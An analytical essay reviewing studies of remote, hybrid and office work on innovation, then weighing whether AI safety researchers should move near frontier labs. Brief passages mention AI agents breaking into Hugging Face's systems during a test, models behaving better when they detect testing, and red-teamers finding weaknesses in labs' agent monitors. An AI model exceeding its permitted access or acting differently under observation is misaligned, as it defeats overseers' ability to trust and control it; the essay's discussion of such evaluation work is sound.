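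When MIT halted in-person research on 23 March 2020, the number of weak ties on a typical weekday fell by about 56, or 6.2 per cent. Weak ties that had not appeared in the email data before fell by 38.7 per cent. People mostly stayed in touch with those they already emailed but started far fewer new exchanges.

Carmody and colleagues also estimate a total loss of 5,110 weak ties by July 2021, or 1.8 per researcher. The total appears to add up the average weekday shortfall for each of 72 weeks, so a tie missing for ten weeks would count ten times, and the 1.8 doesn't mean that each researcher lost nearly two acquaintances. Averaged over the period, the loss is about 71 weak ties on a typical weekday, out of roughly 900.

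The researchers used weekend email to estimate what would have happened without the lockdown. Few people go to the office at weekends, so losing the office shouldn't affect weekend email much, while a holiday or a deadline would affect email all week. But people who work at home may do more of their work at weekends. If weekend email rose for that reason, the model would overestimate the number of weekday ties without the lockdown and exaggerate the loss. The model was also trained on only about three months of earlier data.

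The office locations can help rule out causes such as childcare, which should affect people wherever their offices are. People in different laboratories up to 150 metres apart formed clearly fewer new weak ties, while the declines at longer distances were not statistically significant. Carmody and colleagues conclude that people had lost the chance encounters that come with working near each other.

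That conclusion is plausible, but the test is weaker than it looks. For offices 150 to 650 metres apart, the best estimate was a loss of about 2,070 new ties, compared with 590 for the closer offices. The estimate for the more distant offices was so imprecise that the true loss could have been zero. Neighbouring laboratories may also share equipment, in which case their researchers would have had less to email about when the laboratories closed, even if chance encounters had never mattered.

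Email is also an imperfect record of who talks to whom. The number of new weak ties within the same laboratory rose after the lockdown, probably because people began to email questions they used to ask aloud. If neighbours in different laboratories also moved some of their conversations to email, they lost more contact than the email data show.

### Fewer contacts, but not fewer ideas

If weak ties are an important source of ideas, people should have had fewer ideas during the lockdown. *Employee innovation during office work, work from home and hybrid work* (Gibbs, Mengel and Siemroth, 2024) tested this at HCL Technologies, an Indian IT services company. The study followed more than 48,000 employees as the company moved from office work to home working and then to hybrid work. Employees can submit suggestions through an online portal, alone or with colleagues. A supervisor and then a panel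 of executives review each suggestion, and clients rate some of them. The portal worked the same way throughout the study.

People working entirely from home submitted as many ideas as they had in the office. The study would very likely have detected a drop even half as large as the one it found later. Brucks and Levav's pairs came up with fewer ideas over video, but they had only five minutes, while an HCL employee had all month and could think alone.

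In the hybrid period, employees submitted 22 per cent fewer ideas than they had in the office. The average employee submitted about one idea every nine years in the office, and about one every twelve years under hybrid work.

This is odd if people need to meet in person to have ideas, because hybrid workers meet more often than people who stay at home. Gibbs and colleagues suggest that hybrid work makes it harder to talk. When everyone is at home, they all use the same chat rooms and video calls, but in a hybrid team some people may discuss something in the corridor while others wait for a reply online.

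Office attendance records give this some support. The number of ideas fell more in teams whose members differed widely in how many days they came in. Ideas per person fell about 50% more in a team whose members' monthly office days had a standard deviation of five than in one where everyone came in for the same number of days.

But the teams with little variation also submitted fewer ideas than before the pandemic, and about nine in ten of those teams were still working entirely from home. Home workers' output of ideas had not fallen during the lockdown. Gibbs and colleagues suggest that teams may later have put less effort into online substitutes for office chat, or missed contact with other teams. The second explanation doesn't account for the difference, because they would have missed other teams during the lockdown too. Something unrelated to where people worked may have changed at the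 company.

The study can't rule this out because the whole company changed its arrangements at the same time, so every estimate compares one period with another and depends on an assumption about what would have happened otherwise. With controls, the estimated hybrid effect is a loss of 0.006 ideas per person a month, two thirds of the office average of 0.009. That is far larger than the raw fall of 22 per cent, presumably because the model assumes ideas would have kept increasing. Gibbs and colleagues still found a loss when they allowed for a curved trend, but its size is very uncertain.

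They also report that ideas from home workers were worse. Clients gave a good rating to 64 per cent of ideas from the office, and were 18 percentage points less likely to give one to an idea from home. Because some ideas were still awaiting review, they used only months in which the company had reviewed more than half of the submitted ideas. With most other cut-offs, the fall in ratings isn't statistically significant. They also compared ideas from the same set of authors, and most of the 2,069 sets in the sample submitted only one idea, so those sets provide no comparison.

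*How Employee Networks Drive Innovation, and How Remote Work Alters Both* links employees' ideas to their contacts more directly. Among more than 28,000 employees of a large IT services firm, those who worked with more colleagues had better ideas. People who connected separate groups also helped others in their network. Remote and hybrid work disrupted these networks. These findings make the losses at Microsoft and MIT more worrying, although people with good ideas may also attract more collaborators.

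### Patents and apps

Patents are closer to inventions than suggestions at an IT company, which are mostly small improvements. Davison's *When Working From Home Matters* uses local politics to study how working from home affects patenting. After the pandemic began, people in US counties with strong support for Donald Trump went to the office more often, even compared with colleagues at the same company elsewhere. If politics affects patents only through office attendance, differences in patenting between a company's offices in these counties and its other offices show the effect of working from home.

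Davison found no significant effect overall. But working from home reduced patenting at firms that were highly innovative, large or working in fast-moving areas of technology. These are the firms where being near colleagues with new knowledge should help most. Politics may have affected more than office attendance, which is a weakness of the method. If schools also reopened sooner in the counties where people returned to the office sooner, parents there would have had more time to invent, whether they worked at home or in the office.

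Other patent studies show that people changed what they invented. Yoon's *The Direction of Innovation and Work from Home* found that firms that adopted home working applied for more patents on remote communication technology. Small, young firms accounted for the result. NBER's *The COVID-19 Pandemic and Innovation in Remote Work Technologies* (2026) found that the share of US patent applications related to working from home rose by about two thirds within three years of the start of the pandemic, and was still about 50 per cent above its old level after five years. But these applications are less than 1 per cent of the total, and their growth doesn't show that people invent better when they work remotely.

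More encouraging evidence comes from software. *Remote Work* (Song, Liu and Agarwal, 2026) found that remote work led companies to release more major versions of their apps and more new features, without making them less novel. Companies that allow remote work may also grow faster for other reasons, which any such study has to rule out. If the result holds, it fits Olson and Olson's theory that distance does less harm when people can divide the work into parts. For example, one team can often build an app's new search page without waiting for another team to finish the payment system.

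### Good performance is not the same as invention

The best-designed study of hybrid work was a six-month randomised trial of 1,612 employees at Trip.com, a Chinese travel company, in 2021 and 2022 (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024, *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance*). Engineering, marketing and finance staff born on odd-numbered dates could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while those born on even-numbered dates had to come in every day (Indianapolis Business Journal).

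In the trial reported in the AEA RCT Registry's *Is Hybrid the Future of Work*, hybrid work reduced the quit rate by a third. It had no effect on performance grades over the next two years or on how many lines of code engineers wrote, and there was no evidence of a difference in promotions. Managers had expected hybrid work to lower productivity by 2.6 per cent on average, but afterwards they thought it raised productivity by 1 per cent.

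Because the company assigned people by date of birth, selection can't explain the difference in quitting. But a performance grade mainly reflects how well someone does an assigned job, and an engineer can write the usual amount of code for a product that nobody needs. Even if managers give credit for new ideas, these are so rare that a moderate fall is unlikely to change grades much. At the rates Gibbs and colleagues found, 100 employees would submit about 22 ideas over two years in the office and 17 over two years of hybrid work.

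The trial is therefore good evidence that working from home two days a week does not harm ordinary work, but it is weak evidence about invention. It also didn't test fully remote work, since everyone spent at least three days a week in the office.

### Did scientists do less influential work?

Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues (2025) studied whether remote work affected scientific research in *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact*, the analysis that Physics World reported on. It covers 1.6 million preprints (papers that researchers post online without waiting for a journal) from the arXiv repository between 2000 and 2023. About half are in physics, and most of the rest are in computer science and mathematics.

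The average distance between co-authors' institutions rose slowly until 2021 and then sharply. First-year citations to preprints on topics other than COVID-19 rose until 2020 and then fell. Venturini and colleagues take these trends as a sign that remote collaboration harms research quality.

The timing doesn't fit that explanation well, because citations began to fall about a year before the distance between collaborators rose sharply. Venturini and colleagues also modelled how strongly distance limits who works with whom. In their model, the effect of distance grew from about 2018 to 2021 and weakened only afterwards. In 2020, when lockdowns were strictest, scientists had not yet turned to distant partners in unusual numbers.

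Working from home might have harmed research even for co-authors at the same institution. But many preprints from 2020 report projects that began well before the lockdowns, so a loss of new ideas should have taken longer to appear. And if researchers in 2021 were writing about the virus, or had stopped writing because their children were at home, they would have cited fewer papers on other topics, however good those papers were.

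A separate plot compares citations with distance. Venturini and colleagues describe a "preferred range" of distances within which preprints receive more citations, not the steady fall we would expect if distance lowered the quality of research. Physics World reports that citations fall as distance increases, which goes further than the paper does. The plot shows only averages, so it can't separate the effect of distance from those of field, team size or the researchers' reputations.

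Preprints from 2020 were cited more than those from earlier periods at similar distances. The plot includes papers on COVID-19, and early papers on the virus received an enormous number of citations, so the difference doesn't show that lockdowns improved science. The comparison shows how easily a change of topic can hide or imitate an effect of remote work.

Lingfei Wu told Physics World that the fall surprised him, because his earlier results would have led him to expect more citations after the pandemic.

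A more informative test would compare preprints whose authors all share an institution with preprints by distant co-authors. If citations fell equally for both groups after 2020, the extra distance couldn't be the cause. Venturini and colleagues don't report this comparison, and they have no data on who worked at home. Their results are therefore weak evidence on whether distributed teams had overtaken colocated ones by 2015 to 2020, as Chen, Frey and Presidente reported.

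### Closer to some colleagues

Remote work might also change how freely people talk to the colleagues they stay in touch with. In a 2026 article in the online magazine GOOD, a management scholar at Boston College describes a study of a professional services company whose staff moved from the office to working mostly at home. The study followed them through 2024 and included 275 interviews and about 330 hours of observation. Most people in the groups studied worked from home four or five days a week.

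The scholar expected the employees' relationships to weaken, but they became more open with each other. They saw each other's children and pets on video calls, and began to mention problems they had kept to themselves in the office. When one man's father fell ill, a colleague took over the work they had planned to do together. Before the move to remote work, another employee had been afraid to say that he couldn't stay late because he was helping his mother.

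People who feel safe admitting a mistake may also be more willing to suggest an idea that could turn out to be silly. In Lin and colleagues' data, a junior scientist was less likely to help conceive the research when an eminent co-author was in another city. Regular video calls might reduce that problem if they make colleagues less formal with each other.

But the employees mostly became more open about their personal lives. The study didn't measure whether they had more or better ideas, and a graduate student who tells her professor about a breakup may still be afraid to criticise his theory. The study also covered only one company, and living through a pandemic together might have brought people closer wherever they worked.

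The interviews are consistent with the evidence from Microsoft and MIT, because people can grow closer to colleagues they see on video every day while losing touch with everyone else. That change could help a team develop an idea it already has but make it less likely to hear about a useful method from another group.

### What hybrid work keeps and loses

Hybrid work seems to keep much of what people value about working at home without harming their ordinary output. It also leads fewer people to quit, which may help a team keep its tacit knowledge and common ground.

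Hybrid work only partly restores contact with other groups. MIT reopened its campus in September 2021, and many laboratories had people in for at most three days a week. The number of weak ties on a typical weekday rose by about 68 more than it had at the start of the previous autumn term (95 per cent interval 10 to 125). But the number of new weak ties was no higher than Carmody and colleagues would have predicted from the year before, when people were working remotely. MIT still limited how many people could eat together, and travel restrictions kept departments from holding large events, so these results may understate what hybrid work can do in normal times.

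How much contact people recover probably depends on when they come into the office. At Microsoft, an employee's contacts depended partly on whether her colleagues worked remotely, so she may gain little from going in when the people she needs are absent. Holtz suggests that whole teams, or most of the company, should come in on the same days. In the Trip.com trial, everyone was expected in the office on the same three days, and those who worked from home did so on Wednesdays and Fridays.

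Letting each team choose its own office days doesn't ensure that people meet colleagues from other teams. If one team comes in on Mondays and Tuesdays and another on Thursdays and Fridays, their members will never meet at lunch, even if their desks are on the same floor. *The future of information work* points out that relationships between teams may still be hard to maintain under this arrangement, while a single schedule for the whole company gives employees less freedom and leaves the building nearly empty on some days.

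## What the evidence predicts for AI safety researchers far from the labs

AI safety organisations also have to choose between office, hybrid and remote work, and many of them prefer offices near the frontier labs. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are based in San Francisco, and Google DeepMind is based in London. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had 20 employees in 2024, when TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* described a meeting with some of them in Berkeley, across the bay from San Francisco.

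Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, hires in London but has been moving closer to the American labs. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* announced an office in Washington and another in San Francisco, the latter with three people and a target of at least ten by the end of the year. Its managers evidently think a presence in San Francisco is worth paying for, though they may mainly want to recruit local people.

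### How outsiders take part

Many newcomers start with a fellowship. One of the best known is MATS, a 12-week programme with mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several nonprofits. Fellows work full time in Berkeley or London, and MATS offers remote places only to exceptional candidates, case by case, according to *MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open*. Most fellows have worked from Berkeley, according to MATS's *Winter 2026*, while those who choose London typically want to be near their mentor or prefer to work in the UK.

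MATS also runs a hybrid residency, whose members spend at least a third of their time in offices in London, Berkeley or Washington. MATS tells applicants to pick the office with "the greatest proximity to the labs, collaborators, and research community" relevant to their work.

Anthropic has its own four-month fellowship, with shared workspaces in Berkeley and London. For the groups starting in May and July 2026, it also accepted remote fellows, but only in the United States, the UK or Canada. Fellows needed the right to work in one of those countries, and Anthropic could not sponsor visas. Because eligibility depended on country rather than distance, a researcher in Vancouver, nearly 1,300 km from San Francisco, could take part from home, but the four researchers in Nairobi could not.

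The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) is part-time and fully remote. It matches newcomers with mentors for three-month projects. *SPAR Spring 2026* advertised more than 130 projects. Kairos, the nonprofit that runs SPAR, counted 309 participants in 55 countries in the previous round.

A few experienced researchers now work inside the labs as embedded evaluators, outsiders who examine a company's models and safety practices. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to such arrangements in September 2026, two months after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The two labs have given evaluators very different terms, and the difference helps to show how useful being nearby is without permission.

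### Outcomes of remote and in-person programmes

MATS has supported more than 500 researchers since late 2021, and they have co-authored over 160 papers, according to *Applying to MATS*. About 80 per cent of MATS alumni now work in AI safety or security, and around 10 per cent have co-founded organisations or research teams. SPAR has supported over 800 people and has more than 50 publications, which works out to roughly 6 per 100 people, compared with 32 per 100 at MATS.

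This fivefold gap is weak evidence about remote work. MATS fellows work 40 hours a week, with a stipend and a large computing budget, while SPAR participants fit their projects around a job or a degree. The two programmes also select different people, and some alumni papers may be unrelated to the programme they attended.

Comparing remote and in-person fellows within MATS would be better, but still misleading. If MATS accepts only exceptional people remotely, they might publish more than the in-person fellows even if remote work held them back. Anthropic reports that over 80 per cent of its earlier fellows produced papers and over 40 per cent received full-time job offers, but it doesn't give separate figures for remote fellows.

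AI Safety Camp, another training programme, has run both in person and online. *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)* traced the careers of 101 participants in three camps and surveyed participants from all of them, though only 24 people replied. The main estimates come from virtual camps, so they can't show whether meeting in person would have worked better. One former participant, commenting on the assessment, said the camp's main benefit was encouragement to see oneself as a researcher, and guessed this would work 20 times better in person. But *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* found that people tended to think they would prefer the remote version, although they hadn't tried both.

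None of these programmes seems to have published a comparison that separates the effects of location from those of selection and funding. Predictions about safety researchers therefore have to come from studies of other fields.

### How well those studies fit

A safety team that shares an office in Prague counts as colocated, like the four researchers in Nairobi, so the distance penalty applies only when a member writes a paper with somebody at a lab. The evidence on clusters and neighbours is more relevant to the team's own projects, and it is mixed.

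Lin and colleagues excluded conference papers, but machine learning researchers publish many of their main results at conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML. The journal articles in the study may come from a different sort of project. Distance might hurt machine learning less than chemistry or biology, because collaborators can share exact copies of code and data and run the same experiment from anywhere. But training a very large model takes know-how that companies don't publish, so distance could hurt that kind of work more. Venturini and colleagues' study of preprints covers a lot of computer science, but it measured first-year citations during a pandemic, so it is a poor substitute.

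A disruptive paper is not necessarily useful for safety either. A new training method could displace all its predecessors and make models more dangerous. Useful safety work may also not be disruptive. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. Fixing them could make the company safer even if no scientist cites the report. A careful study showing that a popular safety technique fails might even get a negative disruption score, because later authors would cite it together with the paper that proposed the technique.

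Safety researchers also have less time than most scientists. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, lists how long outside evaluators have had to test models before release, and several tests lasted about a week or two. If two evaluators whose working days don't overlap needed three days to settle a misunderstanding, they would lose almost half of a seven-day test. The same delay would hardly matter in a three-year biology project. For this kind of work, coordination problems could matter much more than the average penalty suggests.

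### What distance is likely to change

The safest prediction is that researchers far from the labs will start fewer projects with lab staff through chance meetings. The moves at Jussieu, the experiment at Harvard and the cancelled political science conference all support this. The direction is very likely right, but the size of the effect is unknown, as is the quality of the missed partners. Fellowships may also replace some chance meetings, since a researcher can find a lab mentor through a list of SPAR projects.

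Visa decisions could provide a test. *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow* offered London as a fallback to people who couldn't get a US visa. Researchers could compare fellows of the same nationality who all wanted to go to Berkeley, some of whom got visas and some of whom didn't. If both groups later wrote equally often with staff at the San Francisco labs, the prediction would look wrong. (London has labs too, so the comparison shouldn't count collaborations with their staff.)

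Distant researchers will probably also contribute less to conceiving the projects they do share with lab staff. Lin and colleagues found only a small drop when they compared the same pairs of scientists working remotely and on site, but the raw gap was much larger among authors of very unequal standing. A newcomer working with a well-known lab researcher is in that position.

This prediction deserves only moderate confidence, because programme rules may matter more than location. SPAR applicants choose from a list of projects, and mentors lead the projects in Anthropic's fellowship, so a fellow may have little influence on the original idea even if she works in person. The MATS residency asks applicants to propose their own work, which may do more for a junior researcher's independence than working in person would. To test the effect of distance, a programme could ask each mentor's remote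 and in-person fellows who came up with which ideas. If the remote fellows contributed as many ideas as the in-person fellows, distance probably isn't the problem.

Newcomers far from the labs will probably also be slower to learn what lab researchers know but haven't published. A newcomer may spend two months on a method that everyone in a San Francisco office knows doesn't work. This prediction is fairly strong for beginners, because among software engineers, feedback from nearby colleagues mainly helped the young and the newly hired. It is much weaker for established researchers, since German scientists in the 1930s seem to have lost little when excellent colleagues were dismissed from their departments.

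Secrecy makes conversation more valuable but also limits what people can say. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not the company was right, other employees will probably be more careful about what they say in informal conversations.

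AI tools may be reducing how much people learn from colleagues, even at the labs. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and interviewed 53 in 2025. In *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, Shibu (2025) reports that employees often asked Claude questions they would once have asked a colleague, which left fewer opportunities for mentoring. A newcomer in Nairobi can ask Claude the same general questions, but it can't tell her which approaches a lab has recently dropped without announcing it.

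We could test this prediction by asking researchers with similar experience, some near the labs and some far away, to forecast which methods the labs will report using or abandoning over the next six months. If the distant group does just as well, living nearby probably doesn't give people much useful inside knowledge.

Distance should matter little when people can divide technical work into separate parts. For example, someone can discover unsafe behaviour by sending questions to a model through its public interface from anywhere with a good connection. Even Anthropic's fellows mainly use public interfaces and openly available models. A researcher in Prague could run many of the same experiments with the same computing budget, about $15,000 a month, so funding may matter more than location for this work.

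This prediction rests mostly on field studies of how teams coordinate, which are weaker evidence than experiments, but it also fits what is known about the work. The prediction would be wrong if remote fellows finished clearly less work or made more mistakes than in-person fellows with the same mentors, budgets and well-defined experiments.

The idea that distant researchers will ask more independent questions is the most speculative. The drug-and-gene study found that claims held up better when they came from independent teams, but teams can be independent in the same city. Distant researchers may also depend on the same few people for ideas. SPAR's participants live in dozens of countries, but they work with mentors from the existing field, and many will read the same papers. If groups far from the labs chose the same topics and methods as groups nearby, we would have little reason to expect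 their distance to help.

### How many extra projects would make up for distance

Working with distant partners might lower the chance that each project leads to a breakthrough but let a researcher complete more projects. Her expected number of breakthroughs is the number of projects multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. To expect as many breakthroughs as she would working in person, she needs a proportional increase in projects equal to the colocated chance divided by the distributed chance, minus one.

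| Estimate | Colocated | Distributed | Extra projects needed | Distributed projects that match 20 colocated ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, adjusted | 20.4% | 19.5% | 5% | 20.9 |
| Lin and colleagues, raw | 28% | 22% | 27% | 25.5 |
| *Disrupting Science*, same team | 10.2% | 9.6% | 6% | 21.3 |

About one extra project in a career of 20 would be enough on either adjusted estimate, compared with between five and six on the raw estimate. The raw estimate is relevant only if distance caused the whole gap, which the adjusted estimates make unlikely.

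The calculation assumes that the penalty is a real effect of distance and would be the same for AI safety. It also assumes that the extra projects are as good as the others, that each breakthrough is worth the same and that arriving late doesn't reduce its value. If ten groups are racing to find a dangerous flaw before a model's release, finishing more projects next year doesn't make up for missing the flaw.

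Most researchers would not do every project at a distance. If a member of the Prague team did a third of her projects with lab staff abroad and the rest with colleagues in her office, her average chance would be 20.1 per cent on the first estimate. She would need to do only 1.5 per cent more projects to make up the difference.

Savings from a cheaper location can pay for the extra work. Anthropic offered its 2026 fellows $3,850 a week in the United States and £2,310 in the UK, which is about $3,120 at $1.35 to the pound. With $15,000 a month for computing, a fellow would cost about $31,700 a month in the United States and $28,500 in the UK. The same budget could therefore support about 11 per cent more fellows in the UK. That is more than either adjusted estimate requires, but much less than the raw estimate requires. Savings could be larger in Prague or Nairobi, but they wouldn't help if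 the programme was short of mentors rather than money.

Moving also takes up working time. Someone who loses three months to visas, flat-hunting and settling in gives up 5 per cent of her working time over the next five years. That alone would cancel what she gains over those years by avoiding the adjusted penalty, though she might benefit from the move for much longer.

The calculation leaves out factors that may matter more than the ones it includes. It doesn't count the collaborations a distant researcher never started, the better job a newcomer might have found nearby, or the value of seeing models and data that a lab keeps private.

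### Living near a lab and having permission to study its models

METR's history shows how little access an outsider can get just by being close to a lab. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI for three years before leaving in 2022 to start the group that became METR. The group worked in Berkeley and had obvious contacts at the company. When it examined GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, it still wrote that a reliable judgement would require tests of the final version and would require METR to train the model further, as *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* recounts.

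Being close to a lab also doesn't seem to give evaluators more time for testing. METR did most of its work on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a single week. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in London, received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its release. These are only two examples, involving different models, but they suggest that a company's release schedule can limit evaluators more than their location does.

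Researchers cannot answer some questions without a company's permission. For example, a model may behave better because it detects that it is being tested. One of the main ways to check is to read the reasoning it writes before answering, which evaluators can do only when a company makes that reasoning available (Apollo Research, 2026). Testing the finished model can also come too late. Apollo Research argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

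A distant researcher with permission can learn a good deal. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined an Anthropic report from February 2026, METR could draw on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, all of which Anthropic could have sent to a researcher in Nairobi.

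Anthropic gives embedded evaluators a place in the office and unusually broad permission to learn about its work. In October 2026 it gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't block their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. The company encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Staff get no such encouragement to talk to a researcher who merely works nearby, and a cautious employee may tell her nothing useful.

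OpenAI's first agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, signed in November 2026, show that working inside the company doesn't guarantee free conversation. Apollo will have six people there for four months. But if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches them, they must involve the company before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A critic told the station that none of the four groups can read the company's internal chat system. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

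Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. These rules restrict the unplanned conversations that are supposed to be the main benefit of being close, though Apollo may still learn where to look from a remark in the corridor.

Staff time can be the limit even when outsiders are on site. After the Hugging Face incident, the outside investigators spent only six days at OpenAI over three visits. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it, and that the agents often missed important details or made mistakes. More days on site would have helped, and the right to keep reading the records after they left might have helped too.

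Location can affect permission, because companies may give the deepest access only on their own premises. They have good reasons to worry about security. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A lab might reasonably let an outsider use an unreleased model on a company laptop in its office but not in another country. She would then have to travel to get access, even if she could do the analysis just as well from home.

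### Moving, visiting or staying away

Moving makes most sense for a beginner who wants to work at a lab, or who lives where nobody else studies AI safety. She has the most to learn from colleagues and fewer local collaborators to leave behind. Anthropic offered jobs to over 40 per cent of its earlier fellows, which suggests that a fellowship can lead directly to a job there, though the company looks for fellows who are interested in joining it and might have hired some of them anyway. An established researcher with a good team in Prague has much less to gain, unless her research needs access available only on site.

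The clearest effects of proximity, among the startups and at Jussieu, came from sharing a building. A researcher who does move should therefore benefit much more from a desk in a shared workspace that lab staff visit than from living in San Francisco and working from home.

Visiting is probably the best choice for people who already have a collaborator at a lab. They can work out the idea in person and do the more separable work at home. The scientists who searched for gravitational waves met a few times a year, much less than the MATS residency requires. A short stay can also produce results by itself. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system in three weeks.

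Visitors have to plan around other people's schedules. Anthropic expects its staff to be in an office at least 25 per cent of the time, so a visitor might have only a one in four chance of finding a particular person there on a given day. A week when the whole team has agreed to come in would be more useful than a longer visit when most of them are at home.

Staying away is sensible for someone who already has good colleagues nearby, can do her work with public models and would lose a lot of time or money by moving. It is the only option for some people who can't get a visa. It may also suit a group that wants to check the labs' favourite methods independently, provided the group deliberately chooses its own methods. If it takes its projects from lab mentors and uses their code, living in Prague won't make its results any more independent.
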